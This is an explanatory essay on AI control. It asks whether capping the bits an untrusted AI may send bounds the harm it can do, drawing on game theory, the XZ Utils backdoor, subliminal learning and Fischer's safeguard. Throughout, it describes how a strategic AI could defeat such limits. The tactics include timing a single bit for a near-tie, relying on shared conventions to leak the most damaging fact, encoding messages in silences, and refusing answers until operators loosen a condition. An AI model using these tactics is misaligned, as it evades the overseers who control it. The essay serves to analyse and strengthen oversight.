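A very simple chaotic system shows why. Its state is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles each day and then loses any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. A day is stormy if the number is at least one half, and calm otherwise. If the starting number is increased by 2^-30, or about a billionth, the gap between the original and the changed version doubles every day. It is about a millionth after 10 days, a thousandth after 20, and exactly one half after 29, so the change always reverses the weather on day 29.

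The nudge is certain to change the weather that day, but someone who wants a storm doesn't know whether to nudge. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the weather on day 29 depends on the 30th digit of the starting number. For someone who doesn't know that digit, the chance of a storm is 50% with or without the nudge, just as under the odd-number rule. Finding the digit requires a measurement accurate to about a billionth, and each further day ahead requires one more binary digit of accuracy.

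The real atmosphere is much harder to aim. If small errors doubled every two days, aiming a month ahead would take about 15 more bits of precision for every quantity whose errors grow at that rate. For a million such quantities, that is 15 million bits. The sender would also have to allow for every other disturbance during that month, including those as small as the flap of a butterfly's wings.

A bit is consequential if changing it would change what happens later. It is steerable if the sender can tell which choice makes the desired outcome more likely. Almost any bit an AI sends may be consequential. For example, if an AI gives one valid proof instead of another, its readers will move and breathe a little differently, and some weeks later the weather may be different everywhere. But if the AI can't predict how the weather will differ, its choice makes a disaster no more likely than a random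 choice would.

Repeated access makes steering much easier. In the doubling system, someone who can measure the number only to about a thousandth can aim nine days ahead, then measure again and nudge it slightly again. Touchette and Lloyd's requirement of one new bit of observation per step describes this kind of continuous control. A sender that gets only one message has to aim entirely at the start. Regular access also helps defenders, who can undo a nudge while its effects are still small.

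### Waiting for a near-tie, and preventing one

A vote is much easier to steer than the weather, because the voter knows which outcome their vote favors. The voter usually doesn't know whether that vote will be decisive. In a single majority vote, this uncertainty doesn't change how to vote, but it matters a great deal to a sender that wants to cheat rarely. Such a sender could vote honestly until it sees the others tied, and only then vote for the outcome it wants. If eight others vote at random, the chance of at least one tie in ten rounds of voting is 96%. The sender can't wait for a tie if everyone votes at the same time and in secret.

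One vote can't change the result when the margin is wide enough, but requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily widen the margin. If a committee of nine needs seven yes votes, one member decides the result when exactly six of the other eight vote yes. If members vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance of that is 11%, compared with a 27% chance of one member deciding under majority rule. But if each of the others is 75% likely to vote yes, the chance is 31%, compared with 9% under majority rule. The larger majority only changes the number of other yes votes at which one member decides, here from four to six, and six is the most likely number when each of the others is 75% likely to vote yes.

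Ord and Gelman both argue that recounts spread out a vote's effect without removing it. They are replying to the objection that one vote can never decide a real election because officials would recount any result that close. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, for instance, Al Franken trailed by 215 votes out of about 2.8 million after the first count and won by 312 after the recount and court challenges. Suppose each extra vote within a range of 1,000 raises a candidate's chance of winning the recount by 0.1 percentage points. The result is about 1,000 times as likely to fall somewhere in that range as to be an exact tie, so the average effect of a vote is about the same as it would be without recounts.

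But the same spreading helps against a sender that waits for the best time to vote. With a sharp threshold, it can wait for a tie and settle the result with one vote, whereas with this blurred threshold, its vote would change the odds by only 0.1% even at the best time.

Repeat votes help if they are independent. If a proposal has to pass twice, with eight new colleagues voting at random each time, the chance that the sender faces a tie both times is about 7%. If the same eight people vote the same way again, the second vote adds no protection. Requiring two passes also gives a sender two chances to block the proposal.

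A later vote can also replace the result of an earlier one. In Virginia's 2019 House of Delegates election, Simonds beat Yancey in a redrawn 94th district with almost 58% of the vote, and Democrats won the chamber by 55 seats to 45.

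## Go signals for a plan already agreed

A go signal is a short message that starts a plan its receivers already have. Unlike a deciding vote, which counts even if no one was waiting for it, a go signal works only if the receivers have agreed on what it means, are listening when it comes and believe it is genuine.

### The Verlaine lines

The best-known example is two lines from Paul Verlaine's poem "Chanson d'automne", which the BBC broadcast in French just before the Allies landed in Normandy on June 6, 1944. In the usual story, they announced the invasion to the whole French Resistance. According to the website WW2 Escape Lines, the message reached every group in France, and more than 1,000 prepared attacks followed in one night.

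D-Day Overlord's *Were the BBC messages really announcing the Normandy landings?* explains that the Verlaine lines were meant for a single network, Ventriloquist, in the Sologne region south of Orléans. The first line, broadcast on June 1, told its members to prepare to sabotage communication routes if an order came within seven days. The second, on the evening of June 5, was that order, and gave them 48 hours to carry it out. Neither line meant that a landing was coming. The BBC had already used the first line in 1943 for a different network, so its meaning depended on who was listening and when. The BBC also misquoted Verlaine, saying "bercent" (lull) instead of "blessent" (wound), probably because a popular song had made the same change, but the receivers only had to recognise the line.

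After June 1, London could give the order on any of seven evenings or not at all, a choice among eight options, or three bits. Everything else the sabotage needed, from explosives to people who knew the roads, had to be in the Sologne already.

Several dozen other coded messages went out at the same time as the second line. In an article on the BBC's French service, Pascal Fleury puts the number between June 1 and June 5 at about 200, some of them decoys. This difference from the legend changes the number of bits London could send. Suppose fifty groups had twenty targets each. With a separate signal for each group, London could set off any combination of groups, a choice of fifty bits. If everybody shared one signal, London would have a single bit and could start only all thousand attacks or none. A one-bit limit would therefore have taken away London's choice of groups but not its power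 to start every attack at once. Separate signals were also safer, because each group knew only its own code and couldn't betray the others'.

The Germans were listening too, and their log from June 5, now in a museum at Tourcoing, records the second line. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, German intelligence had tortured a Resistance leader and learned that the line meant an invasion was imminent. The Fifteenth Army, near Calais, went on alert, but nobody warned the Seventh Army in Normandy, where the Allies landed. In a text that circulates online as *Teletype no. 2117/26 URGENT*, the Fifteenth Army's intelligence chief told other commands to expect an invasion within 48 hours. If these accounts are right, the Germans misunderstood the line but still correctly concluded that an invasion was coming.

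### Choosing between two stable outcomes

A go signal doesn't need a commander who can punish disobedience. It can work simply because each receiver does best by following it as long as the others do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes two countries that both want the same territory. Each decides whether to mobilise its army without knowing what the other will do. If both mobilise, war is likely, and that is the worst outcome for both. If only one does, it takes the territory without a fight. Here is the game with some illustrative payoffs, country A's first:

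| | B mobilises | B refrains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mobilises | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| A refrains | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Only A mobilises in one, and only B in the other. Mutual restraint isn't stable, because either country could get 5 instead of 3 by mobilising.

Nothing in the table favours one stable outcome over the other, so without some way to settle on one, each country may have to choose at random. If each mobilises two thirds of the time, neither can gain by changing its odds. Mobilising then yields 5 one time in three and 0 otherwise, while refraining yields 3 one time in three and 1 otherwise, so both choices average 1.67. At these odds, there is a 44% chance that both countries mobilise.

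In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, Aumann (1974) studied what players can achieve by tying their choices to an outside event. In the simplest case, both countries watch the same coin. On heads A mobilises and B refrains, and on tails they do the reverse. After heads, B gets 1 by refraining but would get 0 by mobilising, while A gets 5 by mobilising but would get 3 by refraining. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, so they never both mobilise, and each averages 3. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a rule for acting on outside signals that nobody gains by breaking alone.

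Suppose someone secretly controls the coin and wants A to win. This doubles A's chance of taking the territory unopposed from 50% to 100%, the most that the bit-counting bound allows for one bit. Before the countries started watching the coin, that chance was only 22% (two thirds times one third). An analyst who doubled that baseline would have expected 44% at most. The baseline has to be calculated with the convention already in place, because the convention raises A's chance from 22% to 50% even when the flip is random.

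Signals can also be private. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes an example of Aumann's in which a device picks one of three joint plans at random. The plans pay the two players 7 and 2, 6 and 6, or 2 and 7. The first player learns only whether the device picked the first plan, and the second player only whether it picked the third. If the first player learns that it did not pick the first plan, playing their part in the chosen plan pays 6 or 2, an average of 4. That beats the best alternative, which pays 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. Each player averages 5 with the device, compared with at most 4.67 without it.

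Each of the two players receives slightly less than one bit, and neither message always identifies the joint plan. Someone who monitored only one player might never work out what the two were doing together, much as a member of one Resistance group couldn't interpret the messages meant for another.

People may ignore a signal if they would gain by disobeying it. Forges and Ray describe another game, from work by Moulin and Vial, in which a mediator's advice would give each player an average of 4 if both followed it, compared with 3 without it. But in one case a player gets 2 by obeying and 4 by disobeying, so the advice fails. It works if the players can bind themselves before they hear it. If one of them has agreed in advance to do whatever the mediator picks, the other's best choice is to agree as well. Soldiers make roughly this commitment when they accept a chain of command. A sender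 therefore has more power over receivers who have promised to obey than over those who weigh each message when it comes.

In laboratory experiments, Forges and Ray report, the great majority of people do follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

### When the signal may not arrive

Both countries see the coin, and each knows that the other sees it. Messages that can go missing are harder to act on. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) describes the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals camp on separate hilltops above an enemy. They win if both attack, but if only one does, that general suffers a catastrophic defeat. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp.

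Suppose the first general sends word to attack at dawn and the messenger gets through. The second general now knows the plan, but the first doesn't know the message arrived. The second can send a confirmation, but can't be sure that it arrives. However many messages get through, the generals never reach common knowledge, which requires that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

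Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned the problem into a game with e-mail instead of messengers. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, give a version with numbers, in which Lizzi and Joanna each choose to stay or go. On an ordinary day, which has a 51% chance, each gets a payoff of 2 if both stay. Every other day brings an opportunity, and each gets 2 if both go. A player who stays on an opportunity day gets 0, and a player who goes while the other stays loses 4 on any day.

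Only Lizzi knows what kind of day it is. If there is an opportunity, her computer automatically e-mails Joanna's, which confirms receipt. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message goes missing. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. If each message has a 1% chance of going missing, the argument runs as follows:

1. If Joanna receives nothing, there is a 99% chance that the day is ordinary, so she stays.
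2. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either the message went missing or the reply did. The message is slightly the likelier of the two, at 50.25%, because there is a reply to lose only if the message arrived. If it didn't arrive, Joanna stays. Going would therefore bring Lizzi an average of about −1 at best, and staying brings 0, so she stays.
3. Suppose Joanna's computer has received one message, replied, and heard nothing more. It is again likelier that the reply went missing than that Lizzi's next message did. In that case Lizzi is in the position described in step 2 and stays, so Joanna stays too.
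4. The same reasoning covers every later confirmation, so neither player ever goes.

If each message has a 1% chance of being lost, the computers exchange about a hundred messages on average before one goes missing. Even when both players know there is an opportunity, neither takes it.

The confirmations cause the trouble. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends a single message, Joanna's can't reply, and they have agreed that Lizzi will go if the message is sent and Joanna will go if she receives it. Lizzi has a 99% chance of getting 2 and a 1% chance of getting −4, an average of 1.94, so she goes. Joanna goes too if she gets the message, because she then knows that Lizzi is going. On days with an opportunity, the plan works 99% of the time. With these payoffs, it is worth following as long as the message arrives more than two-thirds of the time. A one-way broadcast like the BBC's also avoids the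 problem with confirmations, although the sender can't tell who heard it.

Lederman cites several experiments on close variants of the generals' problem in which many people did the equivalent of attacking after a limited number of messages. He thinks this can be entirely rational. The proof that the generals never attack assumes that they are rational, that each believes the other is, that each believes the other believes this, and so on forever. Lederman shows that if this chain of beliefs stops at any finite level, rational generals can attack after finitely many messages. For example, a general who has received several messages might reason that any sensible colleague would attack by now.

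By making the channel less reliable, an overseer can reduce a go signal's chance of working roughly in proportion to the messages lost. But the overseer shouldn't expect receivers to also reason themselves out of acting on the messages that arrive.

### Small leaks of damaging facts

Around the time of Aumann's paper, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how to keep a program from passing on the confidential data it works with. Suppose a customer gives data to a program that belongs to someone else. The owner isn't supposed to see the data but does get a copy of the bill, and if the program produces the bill, the owner might learn something about the data from it. Lampson warned that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike faulty work, which shows up in wrong results. Where nobody can close such a channel completely, he advised reducing its capacity as far as the work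 allows.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that capping the number of bits an untrusted AI can send limits how much its owner can learn, but not necessarily how much harm the owner can do. The difference arises when the AI and its owner are strategic, meaning that they reason about what to send and how to use it.

His main example is a credit score. Suppose the customer's record contains 10,000 bits and the channel can carry one. A program with no purpose of its own would have no reason to leak anything in particular, and might reveal whether the customer's house number is odd. A strategic program would reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. If the owner already expects the message to be about that, the program has to send only the answer. This leaks one ten-thousandth of the record, but may do most of the damage that leaking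 the whole record could have done. The shared expectation plays the same part as the agreed meaning of the Verlaine lines.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The parties lack the shared conventions they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below what the most harmful fact requires.

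The third condition is easy to meet if harm is spread evenly over the record, since one of 10,000 equally sensitive bits accounts for one ten-thousandth of the harm. The condition is much harder to meet when a single fact causes the harm, especially a rare one. If 1% of customers have a certain illness, identifying which of a thousand customers have it takes about 81 bits in principle, or 0.08 bits per customer. A limit of one bit per customer would therefore allow about twelve times the information needed to identify them.

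Getting just below the threshold doesn't achieve much either. If half of all customers have the illness, conveying who has it takes a full bit per customer. With a limit of half a bit, the owner could still guess right up to about 89% of the time. Schroeder de Witt writes elsewhere in the note that limiting harm would require the channel to carry almost no information about the damaging fact, which for a strategic sender amounts to removing the channel. That requirement is stricter than his third condition and safer to design for.

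Schroeder de Witt agrees that in one sense this is only compression, since a short message can always stand for a long one if both sides have the same codebook. But he points out that the sender chooses what the short message will be about. A strategic sender uses its one bit to convey the fact that will do the most damage, and a limit on capacity does nothing to prevent this.

### Do the parties need a shared aim?

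The receiver has to be willing to act on the message. If the program wanted to ruin its owner, it might report a bad borrower as a good one, and an owner who realised this would ignore the signal. Game theory supports this for the extreme case. Forges and Ray note that when two players' interests are completely opposed, Aumann's outside signals can't make both better off than they would be without them. But a partly shared aim can be enough. The two countries want opposite things for the territory, and they follow the coin only because both would rather avoid a war.

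A shared convention reduces the number of bits a leak requires. Suppose the leak could be about any of sixteen facts. Without a convention, a program needs four bits to identify the fact and a fifth to give the answer, whereas with a convention it needs only the fifth. If the channel carries one bit, the lack of a convention provides real protection, because an owner who guesses which fact the bit refers to will be right one time in sixteen. If the channel carries ten bits, the lack of a convention hardly matters, at least between parties who share a language for naming the facts.

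The economist Thomas Schelling found that separate people are surprisingly good at arriving at a shared convention that nobody gave them. In one of his experiments, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it, two people each named a positive whole number and won a prize if they named the same one. Most chose 1. Game theorists call an answer that stands out in this way a focal point. Two people picking at random from the numbers 1 to 100 would match only 1% of the time.

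Language models have focal points too. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They compared how often two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. When told just to pick an answer, the models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people used cultural cues that the models missed.

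Models from the same family matched more often. Asking a mixed group of models to choose the most culturally relevant answer raised their agreement to at least the human level. Extra reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then often chose arbitrarily, for example by picking the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled.

The models had their clearest advantage over people when nobody had asked them to coordinate, which suggests that much of their agreement comes from similar training and not from thinking about one another. This may not matter for Schroeder de Witt's argument, since a convention works whatever its origin. But his argument also requires the sender and receiver to settle on the most damaging fact in a particular record, and the experiments didn't test that. They used harmless questions, and the models in the main comparison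 date from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best. An overseer could make a shared convention less likely by choosing a sender and a receiver from different model families, but on this evidence it would not be safe to assume that they have none.

### The false Associated Press tweet

A message can set off a large reaction among people who never agreed on a plan, if they have settled habits and trust the source. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency. The account had nearly two million followers (DW, *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*). At 1:07 p.m., the hackers posted that there had been two explosions at the White House and the president was injured (ABC News, *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House*, 2013). The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1% (MPR News, *Hackers compromise AP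 Twitter account*, 2013). Newsday cited Reuters data showing that companies in the broader S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value.

Many traders sell when they hear credible news of an attack on the government, and some in the market blamed the speed of the fall on programs that trade automatically. The hackers only had to supply a sentence of about seventy characters, because the traders already had shares and accounts and were ready to sell.

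Anyone on Twitter could have written that sentence. According to IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*, it jolted investors because it came from the Associated Press. The hackers used the trust that the agency had earned with accurate reports. Even if the account could have posted only one of two fixed sentences, one reporting an attack and the other a quiet day, that single bit would probably have had the same effect.

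The agency announced within ten minutes that the account had been hacked, and the White House press secretary said that the president was fine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles* puts the market's recovery at 1:13 p.m., six minutes after the tweet. Twitter took about fifteen minutes to suspend the account, and by then other users had passed the message on about 4,000 times. Traders had stopped believing the report, so prices recovered while it was still spreading. The S&P 500 ended the day 1% higher.

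Anyone who sold at the bottom still lost money, and many other effects are harder to reverse than a fall in share prices. If a Resistance group had blown up a bridge on a false signal, a correction six minutes later would not have undone the damage. Before actions like that, receivers have to check the signal, preferably against a source that the sender doesn't control. The traders could have checked the Associated Press's own news wire, where the false report never appeared.

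## Who prepares the ground, and how small messages add up

A sender that finds a mechanism already in place only has to learn about it. The hackers who took over the Associated Press account, for example, relied on the agency's existing reputation and the traders' existing habits. Other senders prepare the ground themselves with earlier messages, and the bits in those messages count toward the total.

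### XZ Utils: two years of work for one command

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system rely on it. In 2021 one volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it in his spare time. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of the project:

| Date | What happened |
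| --- | --- |
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first small, harmless improvement |
| April to June 2022 | Two other names, probably invented, complain that Collin is slow and press him to hand over the project |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan can now add changes without Collin's approval |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan hides a backdoor among the project's test files and publishes a version that contains it |
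| March 2024 | Jia Tan and a helper press Linux distributors to adopt the new version |
| March 28–29, 2024 | Andres Freund reports the backdoor, first privately and then in public |

Collin had replied to the complaints that he had long-term mental health problems, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

Most of Jia Tan's work was ordinary and useful. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, found malicious code in only eight changes, all from 2024. Much of the rest was documentation and translation. The paper dates the first malicious change to January 22, a month earlier than Cox does.

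The backdoor affected the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine remotely. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that only the holder of one particular private key could use it. That person could have run any command on the machine without logging in.

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor partly by luck. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he described logins that used too much processor time and errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version and 0.3 without it. By then the backdoor was mostly in test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using it.

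The attacker had also nearly lost the mechanism to an unrelated change. On February 29, a developer proposed, as general cleanup, that another component of Linux stop loading the compression library, which Cox thinks would have defeated the attack.

### Charging the sender for the preparation

Jia Tan wrote more than 500 changes across several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). If each involved just one free choice between two acceptable versions, the attacker had chosen over 500 bits before sending any command. The bit-counting bound then multiplies the baseline by more than 2^500, which leaves no useful limit. Counting only the eight malicious changes wouldn't help, because the bound depends on everything the sender could have sent, and until March 2024 nobody knew which eight they were.

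The early changes also gave Jia Tan more freedom later. At first Jia Tan could add only what Collin would approve, but eventually could add anything. Lins and colleagues describe how this trust spread to other projects. When Jia Tan asked an outside testing service to turn off one of its checks on XZ Utils, the service's software marked the request as ready to accept because its records listed Jia Tan as a contact for the project.

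The final command could have been as long as the attacker liked, so XZ Utils isn't a pure case of a tiny trigger. A simpler example makes the accounting clearer. Suppose an AI once chose 40 bits of a program that people then installed everywhere, and may now send only a yes or a no. One of the 2^40 possible programs does terrible damage on a yes. There are two correct ways to calculate the AI's greatest possible influence:

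- Start before the program existed. The AI chooses 41 bits in all, and random choices would cause the damage one time in 2^41. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1, or certainty.
- Start today, with the bad program installed. The AI chooses one bit, and a random answer would cause the damage half the time. The limit is again 1.

Combining the old baseline with the new count is a mistake. Doubling 1 in 2^41 gives about one in a trillion, which looks very safe but is wrong. An overseer needs a complete record of what the AI has sent to use the old baseline, or knowledge of what is already set up to respond to today's bit to count only that bit.

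### Mechanisms the sender only has to find

If another party built the mechanism, the sender's own record doesn't show the preparation. An AI that had nothing to do with XZ Utils could have used the backdoor, but only if it had got the private key from somebody. Similarly, if an outsider plants a trigger phrase through poisoned training documents, the sender has to learn the phrase before it can use it. The key or phrase reaches the sender through its inputs, so a limit on outputs doesn't count it.

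Sometimes the other party is an earlier version of the same AI, or another copy of it. If the two are following a common plan, an overseer should add their bits together. Restarting the count with each new version would repeat the mistake in the 41-bit example.

Carelessness can leave a mechanism exposed. In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the story about an AI choosing between two databases follows an earlier version in which the AI doesn't scheme. The operators ask dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, study every version and find nothing suspicious. They run the plan, but nobody has set passwords on its databases, and within hours strangers have copied the AI, which used none of its bits to make this happen.

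Fischer replied that this was a different and easier problem, because the operators would be defending themselves against people and accidents, not a superintelligence, and could keep the AI's computer off the internet. The commenter who told the story answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway. Fischer's random condition stops an AI from picking a rare dangerous answer out of a huge set, but it doesn't protect against a danger that most of the answers share. For that, the operators need ordinary security.

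One such danger, a programming mistake in common encryption software known as Heartbleed, affected millions of servers. Even the XZ Utils attacker relied partly on an existing weakness, an important program's dependence on one overstretched volunteer. Przymus and Durieux think this weakness was probably part of the program's appeal to the attacker.

### A code that nobody wrote

Language models can share a code that nobody designed. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, under the name subliminal learning, and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

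1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators.
3. They train a student, which starts as an ordinary copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. Nothing in this training mentions cats.
4. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student model sometimes answers "cats". When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with wolves, the share of one model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best case. In that test, the model had its usual standing instructions, which it had also seen while training on the numbers. Without them, the share was only 12.9%.

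Most of the effect comes from the few positions where teachers with different favourites would have written different numbers. If researchers leave those positions out of the training, most of the effect disappears, according to the summary of earlier work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

A student can pick up the preference because its earlier training linked animals and numbers in the same accidental ways as the teacher's did. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must therefore start from the same weights. In line with this, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two model families in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.

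A common start now looks very helpful rather than essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with controls that had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. These are their results for one family of small models:

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
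| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The student becomes more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, models with a common starting point had no consistent advantage.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to a common training shortcut that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, and the effect vanished when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues produced it without the shortcut, though in a model with only 160 million parameters.

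The receiver in these experiments has a codebook because of how people trained it. Training on a list of numbers that looks meaningless to a human checker, and that has no such effect on most unrelated models, can make a copy of the teacher favor wolves. Checking that an output contains only numbers therefore doesn't show how it will affect a model trained on it.

But the messages were long. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists for each animal. If each list had ten numbers, and each number could take any of 1,000 values, the lists could carry about a million bits. Picking one animal out of sixteen takes four bits. Subliminal learning is therefore a hidden message with very poor leverage, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the teacher meant to send it. It matters for the accounting because a model that writes training data for its successor is using a very wide channel.

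### A thousand one-bit answers

Changing the student took thousands of lists. Similarly, an AI limited to short answers can convey a lot if it gives enough of them. If it gives m answers of k bits each, it chooses mk bits in all, because each answer multiplies the number of possible sequences by 2^k.

The operators can spell out any file with yes/no questions by asking whether its first bit is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on. Christiano's yes/no procedure did something similar on purpose. A thousand answers give 125 characters of ordinary text, about as much as a long sentence. A file of a million characters takes eight million answers, or about 93 days at one per second.

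The count stays the same if the operators choose each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose they follow a yes with one question and a no with another. There are three possible questions, but the AI answers only two, so the conversation can go only four ways.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved a result of this kind about scientists who keep reusing the same data. Each new analysis may depend on earlier results, which makes it easy to mistake a quirk of the data for a discovery. The proof runs as follows:

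1. If the earlier results amount to k bits in total, there are at most 2^k possible sets of results, and so at most 2^k versions of the next analysis.
2. Suppose each version, fixed in advance, would have at most a chance β of misleading the scientists.
3. The chance that any of the versions misleads them is then at most 2^k × β, and this covers whichever one they end up using.

The bit-counting bound for a whole conversation also comes from adding up the bits in each message. An AI that gives 1,000 one-bit answers can choose among about 10^301 possible sequences. To keep the risk below one in a million across all 1,000 answers, the baseline risk would have to be about 1 in 10^307.

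That is the limit when the answers can work together. If 1,000 unconnected people each receive one answer, and each answer can do harm only by itself, the risks add up instead of multiplying. Each answer can at most double its own baseline. With a baseline of one in a billion, for each answer in the middle column and for a complete random sequence in the last, the limits are:

| One-bit answers | Highest risk if each acts alone | Highest risk if they can combine |
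| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 10 | 1 in 50 million | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in 25 million | about 1 in 950 |
| 30 | about 1 in 17 million | no limit |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | no limit |

An overseer can therefore gain a lot by keeping the answers apart. But if one person collects them all, or one database stores them all, the AI is back in the situation shown in the last column.

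### Silence as an answer

An AI that may only answer yes or no can often also stay silent. That gives it three options, or about 1.58 bits per question, and over 1,000 questions the total rises from 1,000 bits to 1,585. Silence adds much less when the AI already has many possible answers, only about a thousandth of a bit if it has 1,024.

An AI's option to stay silent matters most when certification leaves it no other choice. Even if only one answer is correct, the AI can still decide whether to give it. A commenter on Fischer's post counted this as one bit per question and wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way. A kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed and thought the danger could be much worse if the AI tricked its operators into asking more or different questions, or into relaxing their safety condition too far.

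His own safeguard shows how that could happen. In the earlier example, a hundred of the trillion acceptable answers were dangerous, and a random condition that only one answer in a million met would almost certainly exclude all hundred. Suppose the AI says it can't find an answer that meets the condition, and the operators assume the condition was too strict and make it ten times looser. If this happens four times, one answer in a hundred will qualify, including on average one of the dangerous ones, which the AI can then supply.

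Counted from the beginning, the menu included both the million answers that met the first condition and every answer the AI could reach by refusing. That comes to about eleven billion answers, or 33 bits instead of 20. The bound gives no protection at that size, and the operators would have seen this from the bound if they had worked out in advance how they would react to silence.

Fischer suggests comparing several different AIs, and scrapping or retraining any that the operators catch holding back. He admits that this fails if all sufficiently capable AIs hold back on the same problems. The operators can also choose their questions beforehand and refuse to relax a condition after a silence. The AI could still spell out a message with its pattern of silences, but it couldn't get an easier question by staying silent.

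### Counting over a lifetime

One response is to count every bit a system sends in its lifetime. This works for mechanisms the system built itself, because the total includes both the choices that prepared the mechanism and the choice that set it off. The overseer can then go back to the low baseline of a world in which none of those choices had been made.

However, the total has to include the bits sent earlier through every channel: answers, silences, programs, training data for other models, and anything sent by copies of the model that share a plan. A count of Jia Tan's bits that started in 2024 would have missed more than two years of them.

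A complete count also uses up the allowance quickly. At two bits a day, an AI would use up the allowance for a one-in-a-billion baseline in 15 days. A lifetime limit can be meaningful for a system that answers twenty yes/no questions and then shuts down for good, but hardly for one that does everyday work.

Counting all the bits an AI sends over its lifetime doesn't help when the AI found a mechanism rather than set it up. An AI that only ever sends one bit can use it to pick the badly secured database. The bound still holds, but only with a baseline that already includes the missing password, and a record of the AI's messages would not show that the password was missing.

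An overseer also can't reset the count by switching the system off for a while, because whatever the system built is still there, and someone has to go back and look for it. After Freund's discovery, Collin had to check nearly three years of Jia Tan's changes. He removed the eight malicious ones and some others that had no proven connection with the attack, including all those related to a feature the backdoor had relied on.

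## Whether the counting bound survives these cases

Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a random condition meant to exclude rare dangerous answers. The story of the AI that did damage by choosing between two databases began as an objection to that condition. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the condition guarantees and how we count the AI's choice.

### Fischer's two claims

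The operators pick a number m. A randomly chosen function then gives every possible answer a label from 0 to m − 1, and the AI may submit only an acceptable answer labelled 0. Fischer uses functions that take only about a constant times l random bits to specify, because labelling each of the 2^l strings of l bits separately would take an impossibly long list. Each answer must be equally likely to get any label, and the labels of any two answers must be independent.

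Let S be the number of acceptable answers and D the number of those that are dangerous. Fischer proved two claims:

- If D is much smaller than m, probably no dangerous answer qualifies. Each one has a 1/m chance, so the chance that any of them does is at most D/m.
- If S is much larger than m, about S/m acceptable answers qualify. The chance that none does is less than m/S.

So m has to lie between D and S, and well away from both. In the earlier example, with a trillion acceptable answers and a hundred of them dangerous, the operators have these options:

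| One answer in this many qualifies | Chance that a dangerous answer qualifies | Chance that no acceptable answer qualifies | Choice left to the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | at most 1 in 100 | under 1 in 100 million | about 27 bits |
| 1 million | at most 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in a million | about 20 bits |
| 1 billion | at most 1 in 10 million | under 1 in 1,000 | about 10 bits |
| 1 trillion | at most 1 in 10 billion | no guarantee | almost none |

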